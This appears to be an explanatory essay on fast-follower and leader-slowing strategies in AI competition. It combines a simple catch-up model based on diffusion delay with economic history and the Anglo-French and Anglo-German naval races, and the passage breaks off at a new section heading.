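# Slowing the leader instead of racing: fast-follower strategy in AI governance and the effect of diffusion delay

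## What a follower can do about a leader's lead

A fast follower is a country or company that lets a rival pioneer a technology and then tries to match it quickly and cheaply. Economic historians have studied the strategy since the 1950s, mostly in the industrialisation of nineteenth-century Europe, and business scholars have studied it in markets for new products. In AI governance it has acquired another side. Proposals to restrain the developers of the most advanced AI would also affect who is ahead, so a party that is behind might do better by having its rival restrained than by trying to outrun it. (The term has nothing to do here with a state that waits for other states to write AI laws and then copies the laws.)

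### Measuring a lead

The *leader* is the party with the most capable technology at a given time, and a *follower* is a party trying to catch up. At the end of 2026, the leaders in AI are American companies, and Chinese developers are some months behind.

"Some months behind" can mean several things. Suppose that in January an American laboratory builds a model that can repair a certain kind of software fault unaided, and that a Chinese laboratory builds its equal in July, when the American laboratory already has a better one. The *calendar lag* is six months, the time between the two equal models. The *capability gap* is how much better the American laboratory's July model is than the Chinese one. The American model might repair 80 of 100 test faults, for example, and the Chinese model 60. The *catch-up time* is how long the Chinese laboratory would need to reach 80 if the American laboratory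 stopped work in July.

Some of a follower's progress is its *own research*, the progress it would make with nothing to copy. The rest comes through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge or technology from the leader by publication, copying, trade, hiring or theft. The *diffusion delay* is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower getting it through diffusion. If the Chinese laboratory built its July model by studying American papers and products, the diffusion delay was six months, regardless of how long the laboratory would have needed on its own.

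Catch-up time can be much longer than the calendar lag. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), describes a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, but it has less left to copy as it closes the gap. With as much computing power as the leader, the same follower would need only 4.4 months. Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures do not describe any actual country. They do show that two followers with the same calendar lag can pose very different threats to a leader that pauses.

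A follower can try to reduce a leader's lead in three ways. It can speed up its own research by training more scientists or buying more *compute* (the chips, data centres and power that AI models run on). It can shorten the diffusion delay by becoming more efficient at reading, hiring, taking products apart or stealing. Or it can adopt a *slowing strategy*, which means trying to have the leader restrained through law, treaty or public pressure. Slowing the leader does not speed up the follower, and may slow it down, because a leader that produces less gives the follower less to copy.

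Economic models of AI competition have begun to include the option of slowing a rival. The American research organisation RAND models two economies in which gaps in technology quality, technology use and hardware affect one another. In similar simulations, the essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* tests one follower that slows the leader's frontier progress and restricts its capacity to scale up, and another that limits how widely the leader's technology spreads. Both followers react only once they can see an income gap, and the essay warns that the time for a useful response runs out quickly.

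### Why followers can move faster than leaders

The classic account of how arriving late can help is *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), by the Harvard economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. He argued that countries that industrialised late often did so at a different speed and by different means, contrary to the Marxian idea that backward countries follow the same path as advanced ones.

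Gerschenkron argued that as Britain industrialised, it built up a stock of machines and methods that a latecomer could take over ready-made. The longer the latecomer waited, the larger this stock became, and the greater the tension between the country's actual condition and what it could see was possible elsewhere. *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness* (St John, 2021) gives rough growth rates that fit the pattern: British industry grew by around 2–3% a year during the Industrial Revolution, German industry by around 6%, and Russian industry by 8% in the 1890s. Small industries tend to grow fast in percentage terms anyway, but Gerschenkron also argued that a latecomer's first modern factories could use the best technology of their own day instead of Britain's technology of a century earlier.

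Latecomers usually lacked things Britain had, such as private capital and experienced entrepreneurs, and had to find substitutes. In Germany, large banks raised the money. In Russia, which started further behind, the state took on much of this role. Fishlow (2003), in a review essay on Gerschenkron's book, draws out the general claim that the more backward an economy was, the more it depended on borrowed technology and intervention in the market. He also criticises the theory for explaining little about the many countries that failed to develop at all. St John is harsher and finds the model too poorly specified to explain industrialisation convincingly.

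*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) argues that a follower gains more than a leader from replacing old equipment. When a leader replaces a twenty-year-old machine, it gains twenty years of technical progress. A follower's machine of the same age was already out of date when it was installed, so replacing it with the best current model brings a bigger jump. In AI, the equivalent is filling a data centre with this year's chips, if the follower can buy them. The advantage shrinks as the follower modernises, because it has fewer obsolete machines left to replace and less left to gain.

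Abramovitz tested the idea on productivity figures for 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. If the idea is right, the countries that began with the lowest productivity should have grown fastest. Over the whole period they did, almost without exception, with a rank correlation of −0.97 between starting level and later growth, where −1 would be a perfect fit. The relationship was weaker over shorter periods. The correlation was −0.92 from 1950 to 1979 but only −0.32 from 1870 to 1890, and it was positive between 1938 and 1950, years of war and reconstruction. All 16 countries had also become rich by the time anyone compiled the figures, so the sample leaves out the followers that never caught up. Abramovitz concluded that a country's ability to exploit its backwardness depends on its "social capability", roughly its education, competent large organisations and working financial institutions.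 He admitted that nobody knew how to measure it.

The cost of copying is easier to measure. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured it in 1981, and Mansfield describes their study in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* as the first empirical work on the subject. They studied 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries in the north-eastern United States. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products; for the other 14, the innovating firm estimated the cost and time copying would take. Cost included everything from applied research to building the plant and starting up marketing, plus inventing around any patent. Time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day the product went on sale. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

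A discount of this kind makes sense because an imitator already knows that the product can work and that people will buy it, and need not repeat the innovator's failed designs. But the discount varied widely. For about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as inventing, and for about one in seven it cost at least as much. In many of those cases the innovator had know-how that rivals lacked, built up over years of work on related products and not disclosed in any patent. Patents gave modest protection. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented innovations within four years, and the firms' median estimate was that a patent raised the cost of copying by 11% (about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition a competitor could otherwise often work out quickly).

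The 70% figure measures how long the imitator's work took but not when it began, so it is not a diffusion delay. If a product took its inventor five years, the average ratio implies three and a half years for an imitator. An imitator that starts at launch will be three and a half years late, while one that learns of the project early may be late by a few months. The study also covered only legal copying of commercial products, decades before large AI models, and there is no reason to expect the same ratios in AI. The distinction between products that reveal how they work and products that depend on unwritten know-how is more likely to apply to AI.

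Copying can also improve a follower's own research. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* describes how German machine-tool makers learned from American ones by reverse engineering, visiting exhibitions and foreign firms, reading patent specifications, and hiring foreign craftsmen and engineers. Firms at this stage opposed strict patent law. Some then learned enough from imitation to develop their own inventions. The Soviet experience was less encouraging. Lewis (2012) observes in *Technology and the transformation of the Soviet economy* that a lagging country can apparently borrow new technology ready-made, but its economy may not absorb it easily.

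### What the leader keeps

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), a review of existing research by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, gives three reasons to go first even though copying is sometimes much cheaper. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology because it has had longer to learn how to make the product cheaply or has won a patent first. It can take scarce assets, such as raw materials or good locations, before rivals arrive. It can also keep customers who would find it expensive or difficult to switch to a later brand. Compute is the obvious scarce asset in AI, since a follower can copy a training method far more easily than it can build a power station.

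Lieberman and Montgomery doubted much of the evidence that these advantages were profitable. Many studies had counted a large market share as success, and many of the firms they classed as pioneers had entered after the real pioneer failed. Later research supported their doubts, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that going first lowered long-run profits on average. Among European mobile operators, the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in profits and market share when the third generation arrived. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

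Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found that pioneers had better prospects where the market changed slowly and saw no important technical advances. AI's market and technology are both changing very fast, which should favour followers. But some digital products become more useful as more people use them, which makes it hard for even a quick follower to displace the first. Governments may also care about something other than long-run profit. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, being overtaken counts as a strategic loss even if the overtaken country would later regain the lead, because a rival might use a temporary advantage.

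### Making a rival's progress more expensive

The economics of burdening a competitor comes from antitrust law. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that a dominant firm can push smaller ones aside more effectively by raising their costs than by selling at a loss. The dominant firm can profit at once, even if its rivals stay in the market. A compulsory product standard, for example, may shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The paper also cites the *Pennington* case in American coal mining, where an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines.

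The dominant firm can gain even when it bears part of the burden itself. Suppose a new rule makes each additional unit more expensive for the small firms to produce. They supply less, and the market price rises. The dominant firm is better off if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman express this as a condition:

ΔMC_F ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)] > ΔAC_D

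Here ΔMC_F is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost and ΔAC_D is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ, and ε and ε_s measure how strongly demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market, the demand response is 0.5 and the supply response is 1, the bracket equals 2, so a rule that costs the small firms an extra $10 a unit raises the price by $5. The dominant firm gains if the same rule costs it less than $5 a unit, but consumers generally lose.

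In that example the strong firm burdens the weak ones, but in a slowing strategy the follower burdens the leader. A follower might accept limits on its own work if the same limits slowed the leader more. The analogy with prices is limited, because a firm benefits from its rivals' higher costs as soon as the price rises, whereas a follower in a technology race has to use the time it gains to close the gap.

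A rule's design determines whether it burdens the leader or the follower more. A limit that applies only above a certain capability level will at first bind only the leader. A licensing procedure that costs every developer the same amount burdens the smallest developers most. A national law may bind the leader's companies but not a foreign follower.

Some people suspect that rules on frontier technology help those who are behind, while others suspect that they protect those who are ahead. Gan reports the first suspicion as the geopolitical objection to slowing AI, which is that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. *America First*, a 2026 commentary on whether the United States could slow down alone, notes that the supposed need to coordinate with China rests on the same fear of being overtaken. On the second suspicion, Lancieri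 (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes companies that try to capture the rules written for them, and governments that use AI, privacy and intellectual-property law to promote national interests.

The suspicions lead to different predictions. If rules help those behind, followers should ask for limits, leaders should resist them, and the capability gap should narrow once the limits bind. If rules protect those ahead, leaders should welcome them and the gap should persist. Past contests over warships, nuclear weapons and memory chips can be used to test both. In each, who gained is better evidence than who asked for the rule, because governments can misjudge their own interests.

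## How the speed of copying sets the size of the lead

Whether a follower gains from a slower leader depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research and how much from diffusion. Gan combines the two in one equation that gives the size of the lead, how long a follower would need to erase it, and how both change when the leader slows.

### Copying a share of the gap

In the simplest version, the follower's progress each month is

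a + δG

Here a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion. Capability has no natural unit, so one unit here is the progress the leader makes in a month at its initial speed. If the gap is 6 units, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.13, the follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and about 0.8 from copying. When the gap shrinks to 3 units, the follower gains about 0.4 units a month from copying and still gains 0.2 from its own research.

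Suppose the leader halts. The gap now shrinks by a + δG a month, quickly at first and then more slowly. The algebra is easier if we add the constant a/δ to the gap, because the sum G + a/δ shrinks at the constant rate δ. The follower draws level when the sum has fallen to a/δ. Anything that decays at a constant rate δ takes ln(start ÷ end) ÷ δ months to get from its starting value to its final one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The catch-up time T is therefore

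T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

The ratio δG/a is the follower's rate of gain from diffusion divided by its rate of gain from its own research, both measured at the moment of the halt. When the ratio is large, the follower loses most of its speed as the gap closes, so the last part of the gap closes slowly.

The follower in Gan's scenario has a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time. If it has been keeping pace with the leader, then a + 6δ = 1, and the only values that also give a twelve-month catch-up time are a δ of about 0.133 and an a of about 0.203. Each month, diffusion advances this follower by about 13% of the gap. Its own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's speed, and diffusion supplies the other four fifths of its progress.

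If the leader halted, a follower that copies it would close half of the gap in a little under four months and 69% in six. Closing the remaining 31% would take another six months. A follower that had kept the same pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, because none of its progress depended on the leader.

### Slowing the leader without stopping it

A leader that slows down still adds to the gap while the follower reduces it. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δG each month. A small gap will grow, because it leaves the follower little to copy, and a large one will shrink. The gap settles where the two parties move at the same speed:

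resting gap = (v − a) ÷ δ

Dividing by the leader's speed turns this into months:

resting calendar lag = (1 − a/v) ÷ δ

As the leader speeds up, the gap can grow without limit, but a follower with the same δ will never settle more than 1/δ months behind, or about 7.5 months in the example, because a faster leader also gives it more to copy. A follower with no research of its own would settle exactly 1/δ months behind, so 1/δ is the average diffusion delay.

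The table shows how changing one thing at a time affects the follower in the example. All the values are steady states, which the two parties approach only gradually.

| Change | Speed of both parties (units a month) | Gap (units) | Calendar lag (months) | Catch-up time after a halt (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Leader's speed halves | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Leader's speed doubles | 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
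| Follower's own research doubles | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| δ doubles | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| δ halves | 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

Halving the leader's speed cuts the gap by about 63% but the lag by only a quarter. Doubling the follower's own research has the same effect on the lag and the catch-up time, because both depend only on the ratio of the follower's research rate, a, to the leader's speed, v. Slowing the leader is the best of the follower's three strategies for narrowing the gap, but copying faster is better for getting each new capability sooner.

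The table also shows that halving the leader's speed eventually halves the follower's, because the follower's gain from diffusion drops from 0.8 units a month to 0.3. If the follower instead doubles its own research or its rate of copying, it still advances by 1 unit a month once the gap has settled. In the first year after the slowdown, the leader gains 6 units instead of 12 and the follower gains 9 instead of 12. The follower is then closer to the leader but less capable than it would have been. A government that fears the leader's weapons might accept that tradeoff, but one that mainly wants better medicine or more productive factories would be worse off.

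People who want to slow American laboratories cite the same effect in support of their case. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, argues that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal. *America First* reaches a similar conclusion about open models from the rest of the world, but it relies on one researcher's rough estimate of where those models' progress comes from.

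The calendar lag is a poor guide while the gap is still adjusting to a slowdown. When the leader in the example drops to half speed, the lag rises from six months to a peak of 7.3 months about seven months later. It takes a year to return to six months, so judged by the lag, the slowdown would seem to have failed for that whole year, even though the gap halves in that time. The lag rises at first because the follower is still covering ground that the leader crossed at full speed, and the follower covers it more slowly because the shrinking gap leaves it less to copy.

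The follower overtakes only if the leader's speed falls below a, the speed of the follower's own research. If the leader in the example slowed to a tenth of its initial speed, it would lose its lead after about 16 months. Diffusion then stops, since the follower has nothing left to copy. Gan does not let the former leader copy the new one, though it presumably would, so the overtaking might be less lasting than it looks.

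### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan's full model replaces the constant speeds with accelerating ones. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models get better at helping. On these assumptions, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, which gives the initial diffusion share of 81%. At equal capability, its own research would run at about 13% of the leader's pace. This is lower than the one-fifth in the constant-speed example because a follower whose research accelerates can start more slowly and still catch up in twelve months.

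Most of the inputs are assumptions. Besides the lag and the catch-up time, the model uses an 18-month takeoff period, which Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project. He assumes that compute doubles every six months, that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and that, with the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. He then sets the follower's own research and its rate of diffusion to reproduce the lag and the catch-up time. Gan labels the 81% an implication of the model, and nobody has measured it.

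The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is sensitive to the assumed lag, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. With a catch-up time of twelve months and constant speeds, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. The length of the takeoff period has little effect. With a period of 36 months instead of 18, the initial share is 82%.

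The six-month lag can be compared with real models. A commenter on Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, points out that an American model passed the level of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on one capability index six months before Kimi's release. The catch-up time is much harder to check because it describes what would happen after a halt. Gan calculates it for other cases by keeping the lag at six months and giving the follower more research of its own. The follower catches up in 9.1 months if diffusion supplies 61% of its initial progress, in 7.6 months if diffusion supplies 41%, and in 6.0 months with no diffusion.

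A leader normally puts half of its compute into capability research. With the main calibration, Gan calculates that it could cut this share to about 0.86% and stay ahead, because the follower's own research is so weak. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute on safety research, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. But a leader close to that 0.86% threshold would be barely ahead, with a catch-up time near zero.

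A leader that is overtaken can still finish first. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for three years while the follower keeps working in secret and passes it. The leader then restarts and completes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6, because the follower no longer has a leader to copy and its own research is slow.

### If copying takes a fixed time

Gan assumes that the follower copies faster when it is further behind. One could instead assume that everything the leader develops reaches the follower after a fixed delay, say six months, regardless of the gap. A leader that published every method six months after discovering it would come close to fitting this second assumption.

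With a fixed delay, slowing the leader leaves the calendar lag unchanged. If the leader slows to half speed, the capability gap falls from 6 units to 3, but the follower still gets each capability six months late. If the leader halts, the follower keeps receiving the leader's last six months of work at full speed and draws level after six months, compared with twelve in Gan's model. The choice of model therefore matters most to a leader considering a long pause. For a follower, both models predict a narrower gap when the leader slows, but only Gan's predicts a shorter lag.

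AI probably has some of both. A rival cannot study a model's outputs until it can use the model, and after that it still needs time to learn from them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of an AI race, includes the first kind of delay by making a company's internal capabilities observable only after a deployment lag. Adding a fixed delay of D months to Gan's equation gives

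resting calendar lag = D + (1 − a/v) ÷ δ

Slowing the leader shortens only the part of the lag that isn't a fixed delay. If two of the six months in the example were fixed, halving the leader's speed would shorten the lag to about 5.0 months instead of 4.5.

A follower can also reach the same capability later without copying anything in particular, because AI models become cheaper to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms both contributed. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for this level of accuracy about every nine months.

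Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs, adapting them from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker and colleagues applied them to training data. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that a developer with a given budget can reach a higher level. The largest investors benefit from the performance effect while smaller ones benefit from the access effect, so capabilities spread without the leader losing its place.

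In the ImageNet figures, the cost fell from $1,000 to $5 in four years, halving about every six months. At that rate, a follower with a quarter of the leader's training budget would have to wait two halvings, or roughly a year, before it could afford what the leader has just done. If the shared improvement in chips and algorithms were half as fast, the wait would be two years. Both a rule that slowed this shared improvement and a cap on the leader's training budget could be described as "slowing the leader", but the rule would lengthen the follower's lag and the cap would shorten it.

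In practice, developers use different methods and their budgets change. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that large investors increased their spending faster than others did, and that their proprietary algorithms and hardware could widen the lead further. They also describe a case in which the leader's advantage disappears. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending improves them almost not at all and smaller developers can catch up. Followers gain most from waiting in fields where performance has a similar limit.

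The paper also helps explain why the lag and the gap can matter to different people. Where AI models compete directly, as in financial trading, the performance gap matters because a small advantage may bring a disproportionate reward. The calendar lag matters to people preparing defences against a dangerous capability, because it is the time between the first developer discovering the capability and others obtaining it. If the leader slows down but the lag stays fixed, defenders get no extra time between those two events, although the discovery comes later.

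### The same lag at a faster pace

How far ahead a six-month lead puts a developer depends on how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower can. If the doubling time were 7.2 months, the same lag would give a factor of about 1.8. This slower rate is close to the doubling every 196 days that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025.

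Gan's equation suggests how such a change would affect a lead if each doubling counts as an equal step in capability. If the leader's doubling time falls from 7.2 months to 3.6 while the follower's own research and δ stay the same, the calendar lag settles at 6.8 months instead of six. The ratio between the task lengths rises much more, from 1.8 to 3.7. Slowing a leader from the faster rate to the slower one would cut the ratio from 3.2 to about 1.5, even though the lag would still be 4.5 months.

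Progress also accelerates within Gan's takeoff period. By his formula, the leader covers about 10% of the distance in the first six months and about 71% in the last six. If a follower stays six months behind, the gap is therefore about seven times as wide at the end of the period as it was after the first six months. A slowing strategy has much more to gain late in a period of acceleration than early in it, if the leader can still be persuaded or compelled to slow down.

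There is good evidence that progress has sped up, but less agreement about how widely. METR also studied Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, and found that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures that are heavily weighted towards programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in these fields because answers are easy to check automatically, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

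Some errors in estimated task lengths have little effect on the estimated lead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. A systematic error in the human times could move the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies the leader's and the follower's figures by the same amount leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so the doubling time matters more for comparing the two than the absolute task lengths do.

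Naam (2026) raises a more serious problem in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length is 33 times the figure OpenAI reports and 41 times the figure from Google. The length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle internally also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If the doubling time is longer on ordinary research work, a six-month lead there amounts to less than the factor of 3.2.

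### When the rate of copying changes

The algebra treats δ as a constant, but a leader can try to reduce it. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on China's access to advanced compute and action against *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 祁 (2026) writes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are America's large models ahead again?") that American companies are now trying to limit the spread of their capabilities. This would force followers to rely more on their own models, compute, data and training methods.

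Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In the worked example, δ is 0.133, which limits the lasting lag to 7.5 months, however fast the leader is or however weak the follower's own research. A lasting lag of nine months would require δ to fall by about a third, to 0.089. If Chinese developers did settle nine months behind, that would suggest copying had become harder, as long as the original values were about right.

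A cut in δ lengthens the catch-up time in two stages. Halving δ in the example would immediately raise the catch-up time from 12 to about 16 months, while the gap is still 6 units. The gap would then gradually widen to 12 units, raising the catch-up time to 24 months. Gan's accelerating model, starting from the same gap, gives 14.9 months for the first stage. A 10% cut in either δ or the follower's own research adds only about 0.6 months.

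Some of what a follower gets from a leader does not work like δ. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through distillation, espionage, smuggled chips and the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which is more useful here than asking how many months separate the models today. But smuggled chips belong with the follower's own research in Gan's equation, because they keep running at the same speed as the gap closes, whereas distillation yields less. A follower that had used its leader's chips to build up its own research would be more dangerous to a paused leader than one that had only copied its models.

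Theft does not fit a steady monthly rate. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or algorithms. In the worked example, a leader that lost its whole lead this way but kept going at full speed would rebuild half of it in about five months. Parrack argues that American companies could use a slower pace to improve their security first. If they did, the slowdown would narrow the lead through v but protect it through δ, so the follower might gain less than the table suggests.

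*America First* notes that a leader can slow its public releases without radically slowing its internal progress. In the formula with a fixed delay, each extra month between development and release adds a month to D and so to the follower's lag. The public might see a more cautious leader with a smaller advantage, while its unreleased models moved further ahead. A follower that campaigned for slower releases could put itself further behind.

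### When compute is the limit

A company that copies a method still needs chips to use it. The AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions, and cites public reports that they spent around a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. The paper still puts China only three to six months behind, even though America has five times as much compute, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

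Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so he estimates that the American laboratory's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory's own research would then run at about 53% of the American speed, compared with Gan's figure of 13%.

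Gan and Parrack both assume that the speed of research rises roughly with the square root of compute, but they differ in how much research the follower can do. Gan's follower does as much as a party with 1.7% of the leader's compute would, while Parrack's laboratory has about 29%. Parrack starts from estimates of compute, and Gan works backwards from the twelve-month catch-up time. Gan's follower looks too weak, and its catch-up time too long, unless Chinese researchers get far less out of their chips than American researchers do.

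The difference would change the outcome of a slowing strategy. If the follower's own research ran at 53% of the leader's speed and the lag were still six months, δ would be about 0.079. Diffusion would supply a little under half of the follower's progress, and the follower would catch up with a halted leader in about eight months. If the leader slowed to half speed, it would move slightly slower than the follower could through its own research alone, and the follower would overtake it in a little over three years. With the earlier values, the follower would never overtake a leader moving at half speed.

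Compute may also limit how fast a follower can copy, because training on another model's outputs and testing methods from other people's papers both take chips. Suppose the follower in the example cannot advance by more than 1.2 units a month, no matter how much there is to copy, and the leader's speed doubles to 2. The gap then grows by 0.8 units a month. The calendar lag grows by 0.4 months every month and eventually goes well past the supposed limit of 7.5 months. Faster copying no longer helps this follower, which needs more compute or a slower leader to stop falling further behind.

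## Warships and stealth aircraft: following a rival's weapon

Navies following a rival faced the same two limits as followers in AI. They had to learn how to build the leader's weapon, and then they had to build enough copies. In the 1850s Britain expected so little trouble with either step that its navy was content to let other countries innovate first.

### Britain lets France go first

Britain had the largest navy in the world in 1858, and nearly all of its warships were wooden. Sir Baldwin Walker, who ran the building programme as Surveyor of the Navy, argued in a memorandum that year that a country with so many ships had nothing to gain from an innovation that would force it to buy a new and very expensive class of ship. He thought Britain should wait until a foreign power built something formidable, and then match it without delay.

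Suppose one navy has 50 good ships and its rival has 30. An invention that makes all 80 obsolete wipes out the lead of 20, and whoever builds the new type fastest will have the stronger fleet. Walker's policy protected the value of the ships Britain already had, but it was safe only if British yards could respond quickly.

In March 1858 France started work at the Toulon dockyard on *Gloire*, the first ocean-going *ironclad* (a steam warship protected by iron armour). According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the First Lord of the Admiralty read the Commons extracts from Walker's letters about the state of the Navy but refused in March 1859 to publish them.

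Britain ordered HMS *Warrior*, its reply to *Gloire*, in May 1859. *Warrior* displaced 9,137 tons to *Gloire*'s 5,529, was about a knot faster, and had an iron hull where *Gloire* had a wooden one. Both ships took about 29 months, *Gloire* from March 1858 to August 1860 and *Warrior* from its order to its completion in October 1861. *Warrior* was finished fourteen months after *Gloire* because Britain ordered it fourteen months later, not because the French design was hard to copy. Some of the delay arose because Walker wanted a ship that would beat *Gloire* rather than merely equal it.

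Britain could also draw on more builders. State dockyards built all three ships of the *Gloire* class, while two private firms, Thames Ironworks in London and Robert Napier in Glasgow, built *Warrior* and its sister. The Admiralty also had four wooden battleships under construction that it could convert into ironclads. Britain caught up with France in about four years. By 1862 each country had sixteen ironclads finished or under construction, and the British ones were generally larger.

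The policy left Britain without a seagoing ironclad for the fourteen months after France completed *Gloire*, and Britain was lucky that France did not want a war. *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads* cites the historian Paul Kennedy, who thought European countries' reluctance to fight mattered as much to British foreign policy as naval supremacy did. *Warrior* also had faults, and Walker's designs for the later *Valiant* class took account of public and professional criticism of the ship.

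### *Dreadnought* and the German reply

In October 1905 Britain did the opposite of what Walker had advised and laid down HMS *Dreadnought*, which was in service by December 1906. Earlier battleships carried both large and medium guns, but *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and steam turbines drove it at 21 knots. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article on copying weapons, credit it with the firepower of two or three earlier battleships. *Dreadnought* made all existing battleships obsolete, including those of Britain, which had the most.

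By then, waiting might not have preserved the old fleet's value. The German navy had known of the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903, and the United States approved two such ships in 1905. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-Online, 2015) notes that until well after 1906, possible wars with France and Russia shaped British building policy more than the German fleet did.

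Germany's first comparable ship, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. Germany had started building almost 22 months after Britain and took about 12 months longer to finish. *Nassau* was slightly inferior, with 11-inch guns and older piston engines. German battleships got 12-inch guns with the *Helgoland* class in 1911 and turbines with the *Kaiser* class in 1912. The diffusion delay was therefore a little under three years for the general design and almost six for turbine-driven battleships. Gilli and Gilli put the delay at three to five years.

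Germany caused much of the delay itself. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the naval programme, feared that more capable battleships would cost too much and break up the political coalition that paid for them. The navy ignored intelligence about *Dreadnought* and stopped research on turbines and long-range guns. When it reversed this policy, it could draw on German industry. The steelmaker Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as effective as 8-inch British armour, and by 1910–11 German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines.

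The German navy bought a British rangefinder to compare with its own and found that the two performed similarly. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets. Gilli and Gilli take this as evidence that the two fleets had roughly equal technology, although hit rates also depend on training, visibility and range.

Germany learned to build ships as good as Britain's, and in some respects better, but it did not catch up in numbers because Britain could build more. Germany's 1906 naval law provided for three large ships a year, and the 1908 law raised this to four for the next four years. Britain responded by ordering eight in one year's programme. When war began in 1914, Britain had completed 20 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*, and by Jutland the British fleet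 had 28.

### Why a fighter is harder to copy than a battleship

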